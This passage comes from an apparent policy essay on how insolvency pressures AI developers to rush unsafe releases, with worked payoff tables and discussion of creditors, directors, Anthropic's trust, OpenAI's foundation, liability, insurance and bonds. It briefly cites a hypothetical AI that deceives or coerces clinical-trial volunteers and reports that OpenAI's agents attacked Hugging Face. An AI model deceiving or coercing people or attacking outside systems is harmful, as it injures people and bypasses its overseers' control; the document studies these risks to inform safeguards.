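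The buyer of a model also takes on new risks. *The New Distressed Asset*, by two attorneys at the law firm Spencer Fane, argues that a sale order can't protect a buyer from copyright claims over its own later use of a model. Courts also haven't decided whether a model remains usable if the licenses for its training data end with the bankruptcy.

Personal data in the training set can also be a problem, because the Federal Trade Commission has made some companies delete models trained on improperly collected data. The Consumer Federation of America cited model deletion in a letter to the judge in the Character.AI case, according to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026).

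A model, unlike a machine, can go to several buyers at once. Creditors have reason to want this because a second license brings in more money and costs almost nothing to provide. But each copy of a dangerous model is another that someone could steal or run without safeguards. Creditors also want a quick sale, because a frontier model can lose much of its value within months. Character.AI held its auction 50 days after filing for bankruptcy. That schedule would leave little time to investigate what a powerful model could do or whether a buyer could keep it secure.

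### Whether the safeguards must keep running

A company in Chapter 11, the form of bankruptcy that Character.AI chose, normally keeps operating under the court's supervision. It must still obey state law, including any requirement for age checks. A bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits, but regulators can continue to enforce health and safety rules.

Many of an AI developer's safeguards are voluntary, and bankruptcy law doesn't generally require the company to keep paying for them. The managers are supposed to preserve value for creditors, so they might keep a safety filter running because a scandal would put buyers off, or switch it off because it uses expensive chips. If they keep it, its running cost is paid before the company's old unsecured debts, provided there is money left.

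The judge can attach conditions to a sale but usually relies on others to raise problems. The privacy ombudsman advises the judge but cannot veto the sale. When a hospital goes bankrupt, the court normally appoints a different ombudsman to monitor patient care during the case. US bankruptcy law provides no equivalent official to check that a bankrupt AI company still monitors its models and keeps their weights secure.

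If the company closes altogether, it stops serving its models, so the filters matter less. But the weights still exist on its servers or its cloud provider's, and someone has to protect them after the security staff leave.

### When a soft landing discourages gambling

In the earlier example, the failing developer's shareholders got nothing if it continued safely and 8 on average from a hasty release. Suppose the founders hold all the shares and a stronger company offers them jobs worth 9, but only if they don't release the system. They now do better by continuing safely, which hurts nobody.

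The result changes if the job offer still stands after a flop. AI researchers are scarce, so a stronger company might still want founders whose last product failed. The founders could then try the release and take the jobs if it flopped. With an 85% chance of a flop, the release would be worth 8 + 0.85 × 9 = 15.65 to them, against 9 for continuing safely. Even if they would lose the offer after a disaster, the jobs would have to be worth more than 53 for them to prefer safety.

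A rescue matters most to a company whose shares still have value. A developer worth 30 with the same debts of 20 has shares worth 10. The same release (+82, −13 or total loss) would leave shareholders with 9.2 on average, so they would narrowly refuse it. If the government promised a rescue that left them with 5 after a flop or a disaster, the average would rise to 13.7 and they would accept.

| Company's value if it continues safely | Promise to the shareholders | They get if it continues safely | They get on average from the release | Choice |
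|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | None | 0 | 8 | Release |
| 18 | Jobs worth 9 if they don't release | 9 | 8 | Continue safely |
| 18 | Jobs worth 9, even after a flop | 9 | 15.65 | Release |
| 30 | None | 10 | 9.2 | Continue safely |
| 30 | Rescue worth 5 if the release fails | 10 | 13.7 | Release |

So a soft landing discourages gambling only to the extent that those who gamble would lose it. The staff-and-license deals don't meet this condition well. Google hired Character.AI's founders before the lawsuits began, and the founders kept what they had received when the company later collapsed. Founders elsewhere may conclude that they can sell early and leave someone else to deal with any harm discovered later.

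### A government guarantee

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a conference that the federal government might "backstop" the financing of chips for AI. She meant a guarantee that would make lenders willing to lend more, and at lower interest. After an outcry, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its commitments and that the word had confused her point. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout, because other companies would take the place of any developer that failed. Sam Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and should be allowed to fail if it got things wrong. He said government support for building chip factories in the United States, which OpenAI had discussed, was a different matter.

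A guarantee for lenders pays nothing to shareholders directly, so it wouldn't change their payoffs in the worked example. With a full guarantee, taxpayers would bear the lenders' expected loss of 11.75, so the lenders would have no financial reason to object to the release or ask how the company tested its models. Cheap guaranteed loans would also encourage developers to borrow more before any crisis, leaving them with larger debts if revenue fell short.

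The government may not stick to its refusal, because OpenAI's failure could hurt suppliers, lenders and pension funds at once. Investors who expect it to give in may lend as though a guarantee already existed. Sacks's argument is stronger when a single developer fails among healthy rivals than when a slump hits all of them.

### Nationalization

In August 2026 the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed a different kind of rescue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argued that the two companies might never earn enough to satisfy shareholders, because models lose their value within months and free competitors are only slightly behind. If the companies failed in the markets, the government should take them over, with something like a national laboratory developing the models and something like a public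 utility running the computing.

Schneier and Sanders reject "a golden parachute for the executives or investors" and would bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service. Without such a payout, shareholders couldn't count on public money if a bet went wrong, which avoids the problem in the last row of the table. A government can rescue a company without protecting its shareholders, as the General Motors case shows. The government financed a new company that bought the carmaker's main business out of bankruptcy, and the old shareholders lost their investment.

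Schneier and Sanders don't explain who would pay the developers' lenders and computing suppliers. If the government honored their contracts in full, it would give the suppliers the kind of guarantee Sacks had ruled out. If it didn't, the losses could spread to other companies, and the government might have to decide whether to rescue them too.

Public ownership would remove the shareholders' reason to gamble once the government was in charge, though officials who wanted to stay ahead of China could still push for speed. The more immediate danger is that, before the takeover, founders who expected to lose their shares, high pay and control of the company would have nothing to gain from continuing safely, as in the first row of the table. The government would have to step in before they released a system they didn't understand, but Schneier and Sanders propose waiting until the markets have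 rejected the company.

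## What investors, lenders and boards can do

Investors, lenders and directors can set conditions on an AI developer years before a bankruptcy judge or a government has reason to step in. The developer accepts most of these conditions while it is financially healthy, but they help prevent a last gamble on safety only if they still bind when the company is close to failure. By then, the people who could enforce them may also want to take that gamble.

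### Loan conditions and staged funding

A lender could put safety terms in a loan contract, just as it puts in limits on further borrowing. The developer might promise to let outside experts test each frontier model before release. If the developer broke that promise, the lender could stop lending or demand immediate repayment.

Demanding repayment is a weak threat against a company that is about to fail, because it would trigger the failure and the lender would recover only part of the loan. Lenders often waive a breach instead, in return for a fee or stricter terms. In the earlier worked example, the hasty release costs creditors 11.75 on average, so they would probably enforce a ban on it. They have much less reason to insist on testing. The month of tests that cut the chance of success to 9% would spare outsiders an expected loss of 25, but would raise the creditors' average payout only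 from 6.25 to 6.35.

Investors can also pay in installments as the company reaches milestones, one of which could be a set of safety tests. An investor can withhold an installment without declaring a default, and the threat of doing so is strongest when the company is short of cash. But the investor usually gets shares in return. Suppose an investor is about to put money into the failing developer for half its shares. Those shares would be worth 4 on average if the developer released at once and 3.6 if it tested first, so the investor would gain 0.4 by waiving the tests. A safety milestone is more likely to hold if someone without shares, such as an independent testing body, decides whether the developer has met it.

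Some large AI investments already come in stages. Before Anthropic's listing, Google had agreed to provide another $20 billion on certain conditions, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Google bought about $10 billion of shares in November. Anthropic raised about $117 billion after costs from the listing and a private sale alongside it, so the threat of losing Google's remaining $10 billion would hardly influence it now.

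An investor that would also lose money if the company defaulted has less reason to want it to gamble. Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November, and it also guarantees $29 billion of the debt behind Anthropic's chips. A bet that doubled the share price would gain Broadcom about $1 billion, while a default could cost it many times that. But Broadcom has little say as a shareholder, so it would have to protect itself through its contracts. Anthropic has non-voting shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, and the founders control most general votes anyway.

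Preferred investors can be in a similar position. In the earlier example that included them, they lost 11.8 on average from the release, while the founders gained. Preferred investors can usually veto a sale or a new class of shares, but seldom a product release. Most large American AI developers are incorporated in Delaware, which gives preferred investors little protection beyond their contracts. In *Trados* (2013), Delaware's Court of Chancery said that directors should generally put ordinary shareholders first where preferred investors have no specific contractual right. Preferred shares also normally convert into ordinary shares when a company lists. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that preferred investors elected one of Anthropic's seven directors before it listed. The founders' votes now decide that seat.

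A pension fund or index fund may have a more durable reason to oppose a gamble, because it also owns shares in the companies that a disaster would hurt. Suppose a fund owns 5% of the failing developer and would bear 2% of the harm to outsiders through its other investments. It would gain 0.4 from the release and lose 0.5, and that loss doesn't shrink when the developer's shares become worthless. But such funds have few votes in founder-controlled companies, and the value of their investments reflects only part of the harm a disaster could do.

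### Pay that falls when creditors lose

A company can change what its managers stand to lose by changing how it pays them. Jensen and Meckling noted that a manager who owned equal fractions of a company's shares and its debt would gain nothing by moving value from one to the other. Alex Edmans and Qi Liu developed this idea in *Inside Debt* (2011). Inside debt is money that a company owes its managers, such as an unsecured pension or deferred pay. A bonus that disappears in bankruptcy gives a manager a reason to avoid bankruptcy, but no reason to care how much is left for creditors. Inside debt gives managers a reason to care about that, because it pays them more when creditors recover more.

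Suppose a manager of the failing developer owns 0.1% of its shares and has $20 million in deferred pay that ranks equally with its other debts. The table shows the manager's average payoff in millions of dollars. As before, a month of testing turns disasters into flops but lowers the chance of success by one percentage point. In the fourth row, the manager must also repay $20 million of past pay after a disaster.

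| Manager's pay | Chance of success | Continue safely | Release now | Test, then release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only | 10% | 0 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Shares and deferred pay | 10% | 18 | 14.25 | 13.55 |
| Shares and deferred pay | 15% | 18 | 19 | 18.3 |
| The same, with repayment after a disaster | 15% | 18 | 18 | 18.3 |
| Shares, with deferred pay in a protected fund | 10% | 20 | 28 | 27.2 |

When the chance of success is 10%, about $13.6 million in deferred pay would be enough to reverse the manager's choice. At 15%, the manager wants the untested release again because it now raises the value of the whole company, although the expected harm to outsiders is still 25. Only the duty to repay past pay then makes testing worthwhile for the manager, because it is the only part of the package that makes a disaster much worse for the manager than a flop.

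As the last row shows, a company could easily undo the arrangement by moving deferred pay into a fund that creditors can't touch. The manager then receives the full $20 million whatever happens and wants to gamble. A board can also use bonuses to replace what a manager is about to lose. The US Government Accountability Office found that 42 companies paid their executives about $165 million in retention bonuses shortly before filing for bankruptcy in fiscal year 2020.

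Founders usually own too many shares for deferred pay to change their minds. A founder who owns 20% of the failing developer would need about $2.7 billion in deferred pay before the safe course became more attractive than gambling on safety.

In *Executive Compensation and Risk Taking* (2015), Patrick Bolton, Hamid Mehran and Joel Shapiro proposed tying part of a bank executive's pay to the price of insuring the bank's debt against default, so that pay would fall as soon as lenders became worried. They found evidence that investors expected banks to take less risk when executives had more debt-like pay. They also explained that shareholders may not adopt such pay if lenders don't charge more for risk, perhaps because a government insures them, since shareholders then benefit from risk-taking. In that case, lenders or regulators would have to demand it.

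Clawbacks, which recover pay that managers have already received, can still work after a company has failed because the money comes from the managers. Nasdaq already requires listed companies to recover some executive pay after they correct serious errors in their accounts, but the rule doesn't cover safety failures. A safety clawback would need someone willing to pursue it, and it would have to remain available long enough for the harm to appear, by which time the manager might have spent the money.

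### What directors owe a failing company

In *Gheewalla* (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that directors of a solvent company, even one near insolvency, must keep managing it for the benefit of its shareholders. Once the company is insolvent, creditors can sue on its behalf if directors breach their duties, but they can't sue directors for breaching a duty owed directly to creditors.

Insolvent companies are also allowed to take risks. In *Quadrant v. Vertin*, a creditor accused a company's directors of moving into riskier investments to help its owner. The Court of Chancery dismissed that claim in 2014. Directors may choose a risky strategy if they believe in good faith that it will raise the value of the whole company, even if shareholders would get most of the gain and creditors would bear most of the loss. The court let the creditor pursue claims about payments to the owner.

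The release in the worked example fails this test at a 10% chance of success, because it lowers the company's average value from 18 to 14.25. It passes if the chance is more than about 14%. At 15%, the company would be worth 19 on average, but creditors would expect only 7 instead of 18. Directors who honestly thought the odds were that good would probably be safe from liability. It would be hard to prove them wrong in court, since nobody can measure the odds precisely. People the system might harm in the future are not yet creditors and have no claim to bring.

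Delaware also requires directors to oversee the company's main risks, but they are liable only if they made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or had one and consciously ignored its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Judging by the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it, although food safety was essential to the business. The shutdown after the outbreak left Blue Bell so short of cash that it had to sell a stake on poor terms.

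The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular reports on it. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The duty to oversee safety doesn't end when a company becomes insolvent, since a bankruptcy trustee can sue the former directors. But a board can largely satisfy it by forming a committee and reading its reports. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee of two directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters report.

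Delaware doesn't let directors knowingly break the law for profit, even if they think doing so would save the company. The more safeguards the law requires, the more this rule restrains a desperate board.

Delaware's main recent reform, a 2025 law, made directors' duty of oversight somewhat harder to enforce by narrowing the records that shareholders can inspect before suing. Shareholders can still get board minutes and papers, but have more difficulty getting emails, which often contain the evidence that directors knew about a problem. The law didn't change the duty itself or the rules on insolvency. Delaware's rules don't cover every developer, since SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024.

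The directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, must balance profit against other interests, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how they do it. When the company is close to failing, those shareholders may be the ones who want it to gamble on safety.

### Anthropic's trust

To address this problem, Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders' votes decide the other three, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

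The Trust's majority is less secure than it appears. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains that the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the Trust's choice for one of its four directors, or that director's dismissal without cause, and leave the decision to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. If the employees sided with the founders, the Trust could be sure of only three seats.

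One of the Trust's seats was empty in late October, so directors it had chosen held three of the six occupied board seats. According to loops, the chief executive could break a tied board vote under the rules in force before the listing.

Employees could decide a dispute in a crisis. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, then took him back four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors. Employees of a failing developer may own shares that only a lucky release could save, and they may fear for their jobs. Some would still refuse to support a release they thought dangerous, but as a group they would be less impartial than the trustees.

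Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the description of the filing in Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the Trust can block some important decisions, but under terms Anthropic has not published (Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) carried the report in German). Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board, rather than management, decide whether to release a dangerous model.

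Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) normally lets the chief executive and a senior safety officer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals already create much of the danger, the board and the company's Trust must both approve it. A developer that was falling behind would probably make that argument. But the board can change the policy without the Trust's consent, as long as it consults the Trust first.

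The Trust also depends on its members' independence. One trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. A trustee who hopes for a job at the company has some stake in its survival. If Anthropic ran out of money, even fully independent trustees couldn't pay its bills. They could replace most of the directors, but the new ones would face the same creditors.

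### OpenAI's foundation

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company. When OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object if it accepted certain conditions.

The most important condition is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide safety and security issues. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) bars them from considering shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Read literally, this also excludes creditors' interests. A director's duty on safety would therefore be the same whether OpenAI was rich or insolvent, unlike the ordinary duty in *Gheewalla* and *Quadrant*.

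The weakness is that directors can interpret the mission to suit the company. They might approve a risky release because they sincerely believe humanity would be worse off if OpenAI failed and a less careful rival won. The Foundation also owns about 26% of the commercial company, so its charitable funds depend on the share price.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Zico Kolter, who leads the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally requested delays twice and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, called this encouraging in its *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026). But the group found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. It also couldn't determine whether anyone had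 told the committee about the earlier warning signs before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Kolter was the only exception until the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. Christiano attends the commercial board's meetings but cannot vote.

OpenAI's agreement with California would help most in a sale. OpenAI needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself or a large part of its assets, and the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. California can enforce the agreement in court, and OpenAI can't end it alone. The protection is less certain in a bankruptcy, because the safety committee's right to approve safety decisions comes partly from a contract between the Foundation and the company,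 and a bankrupt company can ask the judge to let it abandon contracts.

### The promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made the unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

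In August 2026, OpenAI's published Charter still included the promise. OpenAI's newer principles, from April 2026, don't repeat it, according to Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026). But OpenAI can't easily drop the promise, because the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists use of the Charter's principles among the conditions of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it stands by the promise and to explain how it would carry it out.

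Such a promise could remove much of a laggard's reason to gamble. The debt-free laggard in the earlier example expected 8.85 from a rushed release. If it could join the leader on terms worth more than that to its shareholders, they would prefer to join. The Charter doesn't offer such terms. OpenAI would negotiate them case by case, and the leader would have no obligation to accept OpenAI's help or pay for it.

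OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and close enough. A struggling company could easily convince itself that no rival qualified. An insolvent company might have to persuade its creditors that helping a competitor would be worth more to them than a sale.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Other promises become weaker when a competitor is careless. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its stated reason was that such a release would raise the danger to the world and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce that danger.

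Under OpenAI's conditions, it must confirm that the release has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition requires little if the other developer has almost no safeguards. The condition on overall risk also encourages the reasoning that Shulman described, because it lets OpenAI count only the risk that its own change adds.

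OpenAI's stronger promises may also be harder to enforce than they look. In May 2026 the company published a separate, narrower framework to comply with California's AI safety law. Breaking that framework can bring penalties, as Not For Private Gain points out, but the framework omits the promise to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of capability.

Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, it replaced this commitment with promises that depend partly on what its rivals do. It argued that if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI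 safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded developers' safety promises were now worthless. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic said that Anthropic's employees had never described the original commitment as depending on what other companies did. The critic argued that Anthropic could have written that condition into the policy if it had intended one.

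The models by Tan and by Fudenberg and Koh give Anthropic's argument some support, because a player's best choice in both models depends on what it expects its rival to do. A conditional promise can also encourage rivals to be careful, if they can show that they have met the condition. The table lists Anthropic's promises under the July 2026 version. Its promises to delay apply only to models that could replace its research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

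| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Try to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Anthropic is level or behind, and a close competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

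The promises to delay are therefore weakest when Anthropic would be most tempted to hurry. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and it has since done more than the policy requires. In October, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus to mean that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic unilaterally announced the six-week delay to its next model. But it was rich and near the front at the time, so the delay is weak evidence of what it would do if it were failing.

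OpenAI's and Anthropic's conditions could also reinforce each other. If a failing developer released a dangerous system without safeguards, it could free these two much stronger companies from promises they made while it was still behaving well. OpenAI could invoke its clause and lower its own requirements. Anthropic, if it had no clear lead, would no longer have to delay, because in that case its duty to delay depends on all its close competitors being careful.

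## What courts, insurers and regulators can do

If a company's shareholders, managers and directors all want a dangerous release, only someone outside the company can stop it. People harmed by the release can sue, but damages barely deter a company that can't pay them. In the earlier example, shareholders would get nothing after a disaster whether it did $500 billion or $5 trillion of harm, so the threat of a larger award wouldn't change their choice.

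Most proposals for fixing this would either make the developer pay before a disaster or find someone else who can pay afterwards. Regulators can also forbid a release, which works whether or not the company has money.

### Charging for near misses

In the United States, someone who sues an AI developer usually has to show that it was careless. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that under current law, courts are unlikely to impose strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, if they see AI as socially useful. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argued that courts should impose it by treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity. Such activities, like blasting with explosives, stay dangerous however carefully people do them, so the law makes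 people pay for any harm they cause. Porcaro wrote shortly after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to trace the attack to itself.

Strict liability alone does little to deter a company that can't pay damages, as Shavell's model showed. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts also award punitive damages for near misses, meaning accidents that did limited harm but could have been far worse. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The developer can afford to compensate these patients, but the accident also shows that it released a system capable of much greater harm. Weil would make it pay punitive damages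 for taking that risk.

Suppose half of the releases that avoid disaster produce a near miss. The release in the example exposes outsiders to expected harm of $25 billion, so each near miss would have to cost the developer about $53 billion to cover that risk on average. For the healthy company with a 20% chance of success, the release would then leave the shares worth about 41 on average instead of 60, and the shareholders would refuse it.

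The failing company's shareholders would still expect 5.35 from the release and nothing without it. They would go ahead even if any near miss would wipe them out, because a near miss might not happen. The damages Weil proposes could therefore restrain rich leading companies much more than a company close to bankruptcy, which they might barely restrain at all. Partly for this reason, he also recommends compulsory insurance.

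The amount would also be hard to defend in court. A jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the compensation, and $53 billion for an accident that injured a few patients would far exceed that ratio.

### Compulsory insurance

A financial responsibility rule requires a company to hold insurance, a bond or other funds before it does something dangerous. A company that chooses insurance therefore has to pay a premium before anything goes wrong.

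Insurance can also make a company more careless, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer offsets this effect, for example by inspecting the company, refusing to cover it, or paying for safety research. He thinks insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophes that hurt people other than customers, since the market does little to prevent those.

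Trout would require a few leading developers to buy catastrophe cover from one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual they own together. Critics of regulation by insurance point to insurers that underpriced risks to win market share, or that encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. An insurer without competitors would have less reason to underprice. Trout would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover, because the risk would stay with that company. He works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, though his employer did not fund the research.

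Insurance is limited mainly by the amount of cover, which Trout put at roughly $20 billion per developer. With a 5% chance of disaster, a fair premium for that cover would be $1 billion. The failing company would pay it mostly with money that would otherwise go to its creditors, so its shareholders' average gain from the release would fall only from 8 to 7.9.

The insurer would want the month of testing, which would save it $1 billion on average. But even waiving the whole premium for a company that tested wouldn't persuade its shareholders, who would expect 7.2 after testing and 7.9 without it. To ensure testing, the insurer would have to refuse cover until the tests were finished, and the law would have to forbid any release without cover.

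Insurance cover can also lapse when a company fails. Many liability policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force, so a developer that stops paying premiums may leave later victims with nothing. A rule meant for failing companies would have to make developers pay for several years of cover in advance.

### The nuclear model and the government as insurer

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear plants to carry private insurance, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps liability at that level, and Congress would decide how to handle any further losses. In a 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers alone would be strictly liable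 for certain catastrophes, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance.

Critics usually object that the cap is a subsidy. It would leave victims of the $500 billion disaster with about 3% of their losses. The cap mainly helps rich developers, since it makes little difference when a company couldn't have paid more anyway. Poor developers are the ones mainly constrained by the compulsory insurance.

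In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout suggested that the government act as insurer of last resort for larger losses and charge each developer a fee that matched its risk. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the risk in surveys designed to reward honest answers, and the government would spend the fees on safety research. The fee for the release in the example would be $25 billion. The failing company is worth only $18 billion, so it couldn't pay the fee required to go ahead.

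The table compares these rules. It shows how much shareholders gain on average by choosing the release over safe continuation, in billions of dollars.

| Rule | Failing company, 10% chance of success | Healthy company, 20% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | 8 | 3.65 |
| Damages of 53 for each near miss | 5.35 | −19.3 |
| Compulsory cover of 20, for a premium of 1 | 7.9 | 2.7 |
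| Government fee of 25 before release | Cannot pay | −20.1 |

The fee works best in theory, but it depends on an estimate of the chance of disaster that nobody can check. If that chance were 0.5%, the fee would be $2.5 billion, which the failing company might be able to pay. Governments also tend to undercharge for insurance when the buyers complain. The US flood insurance program still owed the Treasury more than $20 billion in 2025, even after Congress canceled $16 billion of its debt in 2017. A well-known developer that was about to close would have a strong case for paying later.

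### Making other companies pay

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for US states called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as those that kill at least 100 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Victims could collect the full amount from any developer in the "chain of development". That chain includes a company if another developer fine-tuned its model or trained a new one on the model's outputs (distillation).

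A rich company might therefore have to pay for a failing one that had built on its model. If the failing company had trained its model from scratch, victims would have nobody else to seek compensation from. The bill doesn't require insurance or a bond, and it exempts lenders, passive investors and board members who don't manage the AI work from day to day. A parent company that does manage that work counts as a developer. This resembles the *Bestfoods* rule on toxic waste, which Akey and Appel linked to more pollution.

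Friedman would spread the cost much further. Under shared residual liability, all the other frontier developers would cover whatever damages the developer that caused the harm couldn't pay. A formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue would set each company's share, so that riskier companies owed more. Friedman hopes that developers would then watch each other, share safety tools and agree on outside audits. He compares this with the mutual insurers that large American law firms set up together despite competing for clients.

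In the worked example, the rivals would bear the expected harm of 25. They could pay the failing company's shareholders 9 to drop the release, which is more than the 8 those shareholders expect from it, and still be 16 better off. But if four rivals shared the harm equally, each would save only 6.25, so none would pay the 9 alone. They would have to act together, and Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law to let them. The failing company could also exploit its position, because it could demand more for dropping the release if the release looked more dangerous.

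Friedman also considers whether developers would take more risks if their rivals had to pay for the damage. His main safeguard is that rivals pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its assets. With that condition, the scheme hardly changes the temptation for a company whose shares are already worthless, since its owners ignore the harm anyway. He would allow exceptions to keep a valuable company alive, such as one close to a safety breakthrough. An exception could tempt a weak but solvent company. The developer worth 30, which narrowly refused the release, would accept it if its shareholders could expect to keep more than 16 after a disaster. The exception would have to be very generous, because that is more than their shares were worth beforehand.

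Evidence from insurance is less encouraging. Friedman modeled his scheme on state guaranty funds, through which American insurers pay claims owed by failed competitors. Lee, Mayers and Smith (1997) found that when states created these funds, insurers with outside shareholders moved into riskier investments, while mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, did not. This suggests that companies relied on the funds more than they monitored each other. The result may overstate the problem for AI, because the funds also gave customers less reason to avoid a shaky insurer. The victims of an AI disaster might never have chosen the developer in the first place.

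Nuclear operators have sometimes policed each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. In 1987, federal regulators shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where staff had been sleeping on duty. The institute's severe criticism of the owner's management then helped force out the company's top executives. But electric utilities mostly served separate territories, so they could open their plants to each other without losing customers. A struggling AI developer would be reluctant to show an unreleased model to its competitors.

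Shared liability would give rivals a good reason to intervene, but not the power to do so. It could also spread financial trouble from one developer's disaster to the next-weakest developer, leaving that company with little to lose. If OpenAI's share of the $500 billion were a tenth, it would owe $50 billion, more than the cash it expected to use up in 2026.

### When Texas required bonds

The closest real test of a financial responsibility rule comes from oil and gas. Producers are supposed to plug their finished wells, because an open well can pollute groundwater. If a producer goes bankrupt first, the state has to plug the well or leave it open. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), by the economist Judson Boomhower, studies a 2001 Texas law that made every producer post a bond. A bond is a promise by a bank or specialist insurer to pay the state if the producer doesn't clean up.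 Before the law, many producers could pay a small annual fee instead.

The bonds ranged from $25,000 for a producer with up to ten wells to $250,000 for one with a hundred or more. Producers had to post them when they renewed their annual permits, which happened in different months. Boomhower could therefore compare companies that already faced the rule with those that didn't yet, which helps separate the rule's effect from changes in the oil price.

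Roughly one in twenty producers left the industry almost at once. Most were small, and their environmental records were worse than those of the companies that stayed. The smaller producers that remained pumped less oil, while the largest pumped about as much as before. Producers abandoned fewer wells and broke fewer of the rules that protect groundwater.

Some of the small companies that left may have been careful but short of collateral, and their exit was a loss. Others had probably survived only because they could leave the cleanup to the state. A bond large enough to matter in AI would also keep out startups. It is unclear whether that would make AI safer, because having fewer competitors improves safety in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model but reduces it in Polborn's.

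The Texas rule worked partly because engineers know roughly what it costs to plug a well. A bank can therefore price a bond to cover that cost, knowing it will probably have to pay some claims. No bank could do the same for an AI catastrophe. Bonds are better suited to the predictable costs of closing a developer down, such as guarding its models.

### Strict liability and open models

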